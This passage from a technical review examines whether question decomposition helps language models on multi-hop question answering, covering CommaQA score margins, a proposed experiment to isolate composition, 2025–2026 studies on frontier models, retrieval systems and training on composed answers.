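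Each corrected gap is calculated from four scores, so its margin of error is larger still. If the errors in those scores were independent, the corrected gap for ChatGPT would be −20.9 ± 15.3 with Decomposed Prompting and −2.8 ± 15.7 with chain-of-thought prompting. The real margins are probably narrower, because a question that is hard with one prompt tends to be hard with another, but calculating them requires the answers to individual questions. The data are reasonably good evidence that Decomposed Prompting helped ChatGPT more on the compositional split, but they can't rule out a moderate gap in either direction for chain-of-thought prompting.

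Comparisons between prompts on the compositional split are much more reliable. With ChatGPT, Decomposed Prompting scored 27.1 points higher than chain-of-thought prompting, with a margin of error of about 7.5 points even if we treat the errors as independent. On the smaller test split, the advantage was 9 points with a margin of 13.5. Decomposed Prompting therefore almost certainly did better than chain-of-thought prompting on the new questions, though the reason remains unclear.

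Adding questions would reduce these margins but would not make the new patterns more varied. If the compositional split contains only a few patterns, its scores measure only how hard those patterns are, however many questions it includes.

### Other differences between the prompts

The prompts also differ in how many examples they contain, which is separate from whether a model splits questions. Chen and colleagues list 12 exemplars for Decomposed Prompting, four each for few-shot and chain-of-thought prompting, and two for Skills-in-Context. The Skills-in-Context count leaves out nine separate examples of the two skills, which bring the total to 11. The two most successful prompts therefore had about three times as many examples as the chain-of-thought prompt, although many of those examples were short.

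The exemplars also determine which combinations are new to a prompted model. The Skills-in-Context prompt, including its two splitting examples, can contain at most four of the six familiar patterns. If the patterns are equally common, at least a third of the questions on the ordinary test split were also new combinations for a model given this prompt or the chain-of-thought prompt printed by Khot and colleagues. With zero-shot prompting, every question was a new combination. The decomposer's prompt contains all six patterns, so Decomposed Prompting is the only method for which the two splits clearly separate combinations shown in the prompt from those that were not.

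Decomposed Prompting also makes many more model calls than chain-of-thought prompting, so a fairer comparison would give chain-of-thought a similar amount of computation, perhaps by taking a majority vote over several responses. However, extra calls are not necessary for a negative gap, since Skills-in-Context uses only one response and has an equally negative gap.

Skills-in-Context and Decomposed Prompting both include separate examples of how to read an answer from the facts. Most of the errors that Khot and colleagues found were in single lookups, so better reading could account for much of the improvement. The quality of these examples matters as well as their number. In one printed world, Muntaril produced both Skirtsicine and Premercy, but an example for the handler that deals with people's roles in films lists only Premercy. The chain-of-thought exemplar has the same omission, though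 its final answer is still correct because another film in the list won the same award as Skirtsicine. Such an example could encourage a model to stop reading too early, but nobody has measured its effect.

Reading and composition can produce exactly the same scores. Let $c$ be the chance that a model follows the right plan, and $r$ the chance that it then gets every lookup right. Ignoring lucky answers, its score is $c \times r$, and the two splits are related by

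$$\frac{N}{T} = \frac{c_{\text{new}}}{c_{\text{test}}} \times \frac{r_{\text{new}}}{r_{\text{test}}}$$

For ChatGPT with chain-of-thought prompting, $N/T$ is 0.84. From the scores, we can't distinguish between the model being 16% less likely to follow the right plan on the new questions, with lookups equally reliable on both splits, and the lookups being 16% less reliable on the new questions, with plans equally good on both.

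A negative gap can hide a serious failure to compose. Suppose that ChatGPT with Decomposed Prompting always planned correctly on the test split and got all the lookups right for 64% of the questions, matching its actual score. If the easier relations on the compositional split raised the share of questions with correct lookups to 90%, its score of 73.5 there would mean that it planned correctly only 82% of the time. An evaluator who looked only at the gap of −9.5 points would conclude that new combinations had caused no trouble.

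### An experiment that isolates composition

Schmidt and colleagues note that benchmarks are needed to separate compositional ability from more superficial kinds of generalisation. For prompted models, the most useful change to CommaQA would be to keep the questions fixed and vary which combinations the exemplars show. Hosseini and colleagues did something similar for semantic parsing by drawing exemplars from either side of a split.

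Take two kinds of question, $A$ about the awards of actors in award-winning films and $D$ about the awards of their directors. Prompt $P_A$ contains exemplars of $A$, and prompt $P_D$ contains exemplars of $D$. Both prompts also include the same single-hop examples, covering every lookup that either question needs. If $S(A, P_D)$ is the score on actor questions with director exemplars, the cost of a new combination is

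$$\frac{S(A, P_A) + S(D, P_D) - S(A, P_D) - S(D, P_A)}{2}$$

Each kind of question and each prompt appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If director questions were ten points easier with both prompts, those ten points would cancel. This comparison is a better control than the zero-shot gap because both prompts have the same format and number of exemplars.

The director and actor relations should also match, but in the printed worlds every film has one director and many films have two actors. An experimenter could fix this by giving each world a twin in which the actors and directors swap roles. A question about directors in the original world would then have the same chain of people, films and awards as a question about actors in the twin. The experimenter would also have to swap the format of the facts, because the printed worlds give directors in table-like entries and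 actors in sentences. Using only worlds in which the actors and directors have won different awards would also help, because confusing the two roles would then always produce a wrong answer.

An experimenter could measure reading separately by asking the model every necessary single-hop question about the same world. This would show whether a wrong final answer could have come from a bad lookup. Schmidt and colleagues' stricter score and the compositionality gap use the same idea, but unlike the generalisation gap, neither compares new combinations with familiar ones.

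The model would then answer each multi-hop question twice, once with its own plan and once with the correct sub-questions supplied. For example, it might score 75% on both familiar and new combinations with the correct sub-questions, but 70% on familiar combinations and 60% on new ones with its own plan. Using its own plan would then lower its score by five points on familiar combinations and 15 on new ones, so the ten-point gap between them would come from planning. If the scores with the correct sub-questions also differed, that difference would come from carrying out the steps.

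The opposite test would keep the model's own plan but have a program answer the sub-questions perfectly. The program would need to accept any reasonable wording, which CommaQA's original agents do not. Otherwise, the vocabulary problem that lowered the fine-tuned model's score would return. Any remaining errors would come from the plan. Neither test works as well for direct answering, because a model that writes no steps has to plan and carry out the lookups together, so accuracy on the single-hop questions is the more useful comparison there.

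This experiment would need far more than 100 questions. With scores near 50%, two independent samples would each need about 2,100 questions to reduce the margin of error on their difference to three points. Using the same questions in both conditions would require fewer. If changing the exemplars altered the outcome for 20% of the questions, 1,000 questions would give a margin of about 2.8 points. CommaQA's generator can easily produce this many, and the experimenter could hold out several combinations in turn so that the result did not depend on directors and actors alone.

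A current model might answer nearly every question correctly in worlds with only 44 facts, which would leave little room for a gap between familiar and new combinations. The experiment would then need the standard worlds or larger ones, with chains long enough that the model makes some errors even on familiar combinations.

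## Whether decomposition still helps stronger models

On CommaQA, Decomposed Prompting scored 5 to 28 points higher than chain-of-thought prompting, but the models in that comparison date from 2022 and 2023. In tests on newer models, splitting a question still helped small models a good deal, while the strongest models tested gained almost nothing from it when they answered from memory.

### Nine models answering from memory

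In February 2026, Madhwal and colleagues published the most careful comparison so far. They asked nine models 1,433 questions without giving them documents or a search engine. The questions came from HotpotQA, MuSiQue, Mintaka, FRAMES, CRAG and Bamboogle, a small set of two-hop questions from Press and colleagues. They removed ambiguous questions and those whose answers change over time.

Every question came with a correct decomposition. Where a dataset already had annotated steps, a language model converted them to a common format. Where it had none, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote them, and the researchers checked every decomposition by hand. One question, for example, is which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. Its steps are to identify the founding members, find their capitals, and pick the northernmost. Because the steps were supplied, a wrong answer cannot come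 from a bad decomposition, but the study also does not test whether a model can write a good one.

Each model answered every question in three ways. For the direct answer, it received only the question and an instruction to give the final answer on one line without reasoning. In the single-call version, it received the whole plan and a few exemplars, and answered every step in one response. In the step-by-step version, it answered each sub-question in a separate call, with the earlier answers filled in. It could not see the original question during these calls, and answered that question in a final call using the chain of answers.

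The table averages accuracy over the six datasets, in percent, and gives the change in points when the model followed the plan.

| Model | Direct | Plan in a single call | Plan step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 21.8 | +10.1 | +5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.9 | +9.9 | +7.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.9 | +10.7 | +14.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.3 | +11.9 | +9.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 32.1 | +11.0 | +12.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.2 | +11.5 | +11.4 |
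| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.9 | −3.0 | −3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | +0.6 | −3.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.6 | +0.3 | −3.7 |

The gains for the six weaker models depend heavily on the dataset. On Bamboogle, Qwen2.5-72B scored 31.7% when answering directly, and the plan added 26.8 points in a single call and 29.3 step by step. On HotpotQA, the changes for these six models ranged only from −5.3 to +4.6 points. This fits Min and colleagues' finding that many HotpotQA questions need only one hop.

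GPT-5.1 scored 53.9% on MuSiQue when it answered directly. With the plan, its score rose by 0.4 points in a single call but fell by 7.8 points when it worked step by step. The larger change is unlikely to be due to chance, since the published agreement rates imply a margin of error of roughly five points on the 282 MuSiQue questions tested. The three strongest models also did worse step by step in 16 of 18 comparisons. This may be because a model answering an isolated sub-question cannot use the original question to work out what an ambiguous name or phrase refers to.

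### Why the gains disappear

Madhwal and colleagues suggest a ceiling effect, in which frontier models have already "internalized the necessary reasoning chains" and a supplied plan adds nothing. GPT-5.1's score on MuSiQue left much room for improvement, so the ceiling would have to be on the gains from better planning. Many of the remaining errors seem to come from missing facts. When GPT-5.1's direct answer disagreed with its single-call answer, both were wrong in 67.1% of cases. The plan corrected a wrong direct answer in 15.3% of cases and made a right one wrong in 17.6%.

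However, the test cannot show where the reasoning takes place, because GPT-5.1 ran at medium reasoning effort and could split the question and work through the steps before writing its "direct" answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro also normally reasons before answering. Direct answers averaged 199 output tokens across the nine models, far more than a one-line answer needs, so the count probably includes some hidden reasoning.

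The plan gave the weaker models sub-questions, let them write down intermediate answers and, in the single-call version, came with exemplars that the direct prompt lacked. Their gains of around ten points reflect the combined effect of these changes. The dividing line in the table may be whether a model reasoned before answering, rather than its size.

Claude Opus 4.5 failed most of Greenblatt's two-hop questions when it could not reason in writing, which is further evidence against the idea that frontier models of this period could do the whole chain internally. It seems more likely that GPT-5.1 gained little from a plan because it was already writing its own. Running GPT-5.1 with its reasoning switched off, and the small models with ordinary chain-of-thought prompts, would test this.

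Gemini 2.5 Flash answered questions, wrote some of the plans and graded the answers. It accepted numbers within 5% of the reference, except for dates, so the scores are not comparable with exact-match results. A bias towards its own plans is unlikely to explain the main result, because Flash itself did worse when it followed them. A more important limit is that the study had no compositional split, so it tests whether decomposition helps with ordinary multi-hop questions but not with new combinations.

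### Disagreement as a warning of error

A decomposition plan that does not improve GPT-5.1's answers can still help identify the wrong ones. Madhwal and colleagues reason that a model tends to give the same answer each time when it draws on a fact it has learned, while invented answers vary. If the direct and decomposed answers differ, at least one must be wrong.

On MuSiQue, GPT-5.1's direct and single-call answers agreed on 64.9% of the questions. The direct answer was right about 70% of the time when the two agreed and 25% of the time when they disagreed, compared with 53.9% over all the questions. Agreement is therefore useful evidence that the direct answer is right, but nearly a third of the answers that agreed were still wrong.

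Madhwal and colleagues also report a "reliability multiplier", which makes the signal look stronger than it is:

$$\text{RM} = \frac{\text{direct answers that are correct and agree with the decomposed answer}}{\text{direct answers that are correct and disagree with it}}$$

The multiplier for GPT-5.1 on Mintaka is 42. But the two answers agreed on 93.6% of the questions, so the multiplier would be $93.6 / 6.4$, or about 15, even if agreement were unrelated to accuracy.

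In practice, the model could reply "I don't know" whenever the two answers disagree. Madhwal and colleagues compared this rule with asking the model whether it was sure of its direct answer. They scored both methods by F1, which here combines the share of rejected answers that were wrong and the share of wrong answers that were rejected. For GPT-5.1, the disagreement rule scored 0.66 on MuSiQue and 0.70 on HotpotQA, against 0.38 and 0.51 for asking. On CRAG it scored lower than asking, 0.53 against 0.66, because GPT-5.1 often gave the same wrong answer both times and the rule caught only 40% of its errors. Rejecting an answer if either method flagged it scored 0.75.

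High F1 scores are less informative for weak models. Qwen3-8B's F1 score on MuSiQue was 0.91, but 88% of its direct answers there were wrong, so a rule that rejected every answer would have scored 0.94.

Asking the original question several times can also reveal unstable answers, without any decomposition. Madhwal and colleagues took seven answers to each question from each of four models and counted how many agreed. With the best cut-off, usually six or seven out of seven, this did worse than the disagreement rule for the three weaker models. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it did slightly better, with an average F1 of 0.67 against 0.61. So for the one frontier model in this comparison, the signal may be useful because the model is asked more than once, not because the question is split. Both methods use about six times as many tokens as a direct answer.

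Disagreement between the two answers also does not show which one to trust. Asked when the cover artist of *The Savage Frontier* was born, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the correct date when answering directly. With the plan, it named the wrong artist in the first step and gave that artist's birthday. Madhwal and colleagues take such cases as a sign that the correct direct answer came from a shortcut. That is possible, but the model may have recalled the artist correctly on one attempt and not on the other.

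### When the answer is in a document

Sub-questions can help more when a system has to search for its facts, because they also guide the search. The system in *ComposeRAG* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) writes sub-questions with placeholders for earlier answers, fills them in, and decides whether each completed question needs a search. If the question already states that Dappy is English and Tobias Sammet is German, for example, the system can identify the German one without searching. Otherwise it may reword the question for the search engine, rank the passages it finds and draft an answer. Another model call checks the draft against the passages, and a failed check can send the system back to an earlier step. This checking addresses a weakness of Decomposed Prompting, which treats every sub-answer as final.

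Wu and colleagues report accuracy up to 5% higher than that of pipelines built on reasoning models under the same retrieval conditions. The comparison is between whole systems, so it does not isolate the effect of question decomposition.

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Dep-Search*, compare different ways to split. They used reinforcement learning to train two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, to search Wikipedia. The model can write markers that split the question, run a search, or look up facts saved from earlier searches. The table shows scores for the 7B model:

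| How the model splits the question | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-questions with no stated dependencies | 38.2 | 39.1 |
| Each step depends on the one before | 40.5 | 41.2 |
| The model chooses the number of steps and their dependencies | 42.8 | 43.5 |

This order is expected, because later searches often need earlier answers. But the differences are small. Dep-Search's main results for the same model and datasets are 44.4 and 45.2, so scores evidently vary by a point or two between runs or settings.

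This comparison lacks a version with no splitting, but Liu and colleagues removed splitting from the 3B model in a separate test. Its average over seven datasets fell from 39.3 to 36.0. They say the effect is greater on multi-hop questions. That is true relative to the scores, but in points the average loss was 3.2 on the four multi-hop datasets and 3.5 on the three single-hop ones. Single-hop questions have nothing to join, so at least part of the benefit must come from something else, perhaps more careful searching. Removing the saved facts lowered the average more, by 5.3 points.

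A model can be given the right text and still answer incorrectly. In *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG*, Zarrinkia, Srinivasan and Thomo (2026) studied a system that turns documents into a network of entities and relations, then retrieves about 10,000 tokens of it for each question. On MuSiQue, the retrieved text contained the correct answer for 77% of the questions, but without reasoning instructions, Llama 3.3 70B answered only 35% of the questions correctly.

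They then tried two prompts that ask for a plan. One asks for sub-questions in ordinary language, and the other for a query in SPARQL, a language for searching databases of linked facts. For example, to find where the waters of Paradise Creek end up, the model writes in SPARQL that the creek is a tributary of some river $y$, and that $y$ is a tributary of the answer. The model then traces the query through the text itself, in the same response, without a program to run it. Both prompts are therefore forms of chain-of-thought prompting in which the model has to plan first. The table gives accuracy in percent on 500 questions per dataset.

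| Dataset | 8B, no plan | 8B, sub-questions | 8B, SPARQL | 70B, no plan | 70B, sub-questions | 70B, SPARQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 67.0 | 75.6 | 70.6 | 78.0 | 79.8 | 80.2 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 31.4 | 52.6 | 45.6 | 48.8 | 56.4 | 61.0 |
| MuSiQue | 23.6 | 37.0 | 28.8 | 35.2 | 38.2 | 43.8 |

Sub-questions helped the smaller model more on every dataset, raising its scores by 8.6 to 21.2 points and the larger model's by 1.8 to 7.6. The larger model did better with SPARQL and made fewer syntax errors when writing it.

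Some of these gains come from the models answering more questions. With no plan, the 8B model replied "I don't know" to 52.0% of the MuSiQue questions. With SPARQL, this fell to 20.6%, but its accuracy on the questions it attempted also fell, from 49% to 36%. In other cases the reasoning improved. With sub-questions, the 70B model declined slightly more of the 2WikiMultihopQA questions than without them, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 75% to 89%.

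A single test of decomposition can also show it helping or hurting, depending on the dataset and the wording of the prompt. Zarrinkia and colleagues tested self-ask in a single response, using the exemplars that Press and colleagues had published. Of the four prompts, it gave the 70B model its best MuSiQue score, 46.8%, but on HotpotQA both models scored 8 to 10 points lower with it than with no plan.

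All the models in these two retrieval studies came out in 2024. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of direct and decomposed prompting on a frontier model newer than GPT-5.1, with or without documents. So it is unclear whether sub-questions still help a model search when it already plans its own searches.

### Training on composed answers

Splitting a question can also help to train a model that will later answer without splitting. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, investigated this in November 2026. One of the authors is Brenden Lake, who had designed SCAN with Baroni. The method has four steps:

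1. The model answers the sub-questions of a hard question in order, following a decomposition that the researchers supply.
2. Its final answer becomes the training label for the whole question.
3. A filter removes labels that fail simple checks, such as answers that appear in neither the passages nor the question. It does not consult the correct answers.
4. The model trains on the remaining labels, learning to answer the whole question directly. The process then repeats with harder questions.

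Shin and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3.5 on MuSiQue. Each model first learned from 1,024 single-hop questions with correct answers. It then trained for three rounds, on two-hop, three-hop and then four-hop questions, with up to 512 questions per round. The table shows exact match on new questions, with the passages supplied. "Untrained" refers to the model before the three rounds, and "Split" means that this model followed the supplied decomposition at test time.

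| Model | 2 hops, untrained | 2 hops, split | 2 hops, trained | 4 hops, untrained | 4 hops, split | 4 hops, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 22.4 | 50.5 | 33.8 | 21.4 | 36.8 | 30.4 |
| 4B | 34.0 | 60.5 | 50.5 | 31.8 | 44.3 | 45.1 |
| 9B | 43.1 | 63.4 | 59.2 | 38.3 | 43.9 | 51.5 |

Training on the composed labels improved the models. As a control, Shin and colleagues trained the same models on labels the models had produced by answering each whole question in one step, which helped little. After three rounds, the models trained on composed labels led by 11 to 17 points on average. Accuracy on four-hop questions was already rising in the first two rounds, when the models had trained only on two- and three-hop questions.

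The "split" columns also show that a correct decomposition still helps some models released in 2026. It added 20 to 28 points on two-hop questions, but the models had to reply with only the answer, so this again compares written steps with none. The advantage shrinks with more hops. On four-hop questions, the 9B model gained only 5.6 points from splitting, and after training it did better by answering directly.

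In the third round, 70.5% of the 9B model's labels were correct, but more than half of these came from chains with at least one step that differed from the reference. Some of these steps differed only in wording, which counted as a mismatch because the researchers accepted alternative names for final answers but not for steps. In other cases the model may have taken a shortcut, since at the last step it sees the original question and all the passages and can ignore a wrong bridge entity.

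### Three ways the training fails

Let $\epsilon$ be the share of composed labels that involve at least one wrong sub-answer, and $\xi$ the share that would be wrong even if every sub-answer were right. Shin and colleagues prove that

$$P(\text{label is wrong}) \le \epsilon + \xi$$

If $\epsilon$ is 20% and $\xi$ is 5%, at most a quarter of the composed labels are wrong. They are still useful if the model gets more than a quarter of the whole questions wrong when it answers directly, because they are then more accurate than its own answers.

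Simple artificial tasks show how the method fails. In one, a small network must find a route through a chain of rooms, and the researchers join its routes through single rooms into longer ones. A network that solved 99.4% of single rooms at the start later averaged 80.9% on chains of two to 13 rooms, while one that started at 79.9% reached only 19.4%. This is the first failure, unreliable sub-answers, which also limited the 2B model on MuSiQue.

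More accurate sub-answers don't help when the rule for combining them is wrong. Suppose a model adds long numbers by adding blocks of digits and writing the results side by side. To add 1160 and 2245, it correctly finds that $11 + 22 = 33$ and $60 + 45 = 105$, but joining these gives 33105 instead of 3405. When Shin and colleagues filtered out sums with a carry between blocks, accuracy on numbers of eight to 23 digits rose from 33.5% to 93.7%.

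Filtering can leave the third problem, a lack of examples, unsolved. In one task, the model must find the longest run of a repeated digit. Joining 01111 to 11200 produces a run of six 1s, but the longest run in either half is four, so the composed label is wrong. A filter can discard such cases, but then the model never trains on a run that crosses a join. The model's accuracy fell almost to zero when the crossing run was three digits longer than any run in either half.

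MuSiQue avoids much of the second problem because people annotated its decompositions. Without such annotations, a system would also have to find a valid way to split each question, which Shin and colleagues leave to later work.

### New combinations in 2026

There appear to be no published scores for 2025 or 2026 models on CommaQA's compositional split. Xu and colleagues have tested recent models, including some that reason before answering, but on an artificial task that turns strings of symbols into grids. They ask each model to state the rule it inferred, then measure how far that rule is built from reusable parts. This method doesn't need a compositional split, but it provides little evidence about multi-hop questions.

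The nearest recent equivalent comes from programming. Shin and colleagues applied their method to Bash pipelines, in which each command passes its output to the next. The instruction "output the first five lines, then sort in descending order" becomes `head -5 | sort -r`. Qwen3.5-2B first learned 119 single commands, then trained for three rounds on pipelines of two, three and four commands that it had composed itself. The researchers kept 30 commands out of all these pipelines, although the model continued to practise them singly. They then tested it on new pipelines of two to six commands:

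| Commands in the test pipeline | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All had appeared in training pipelines | 88% |
| One had only appeared singly | 73% |
| All had only appeared singly | 46% |

None of the test pipelines, including those behind the 88%, had appeared in training, although most of the longer ones contained a familiar pair of commands. Before the three rounds, the model wrote only about 5% of such pipelines correctly. It was much better at joining commands when it had practised joining them to others than when it knew them only individually. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern for facts used as second hops.

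By this standard, CommaQA's question about the directors of award-winning films is closest to the middle row, because the familiar patterns include two of its three lookups but not the one from a film to its director.
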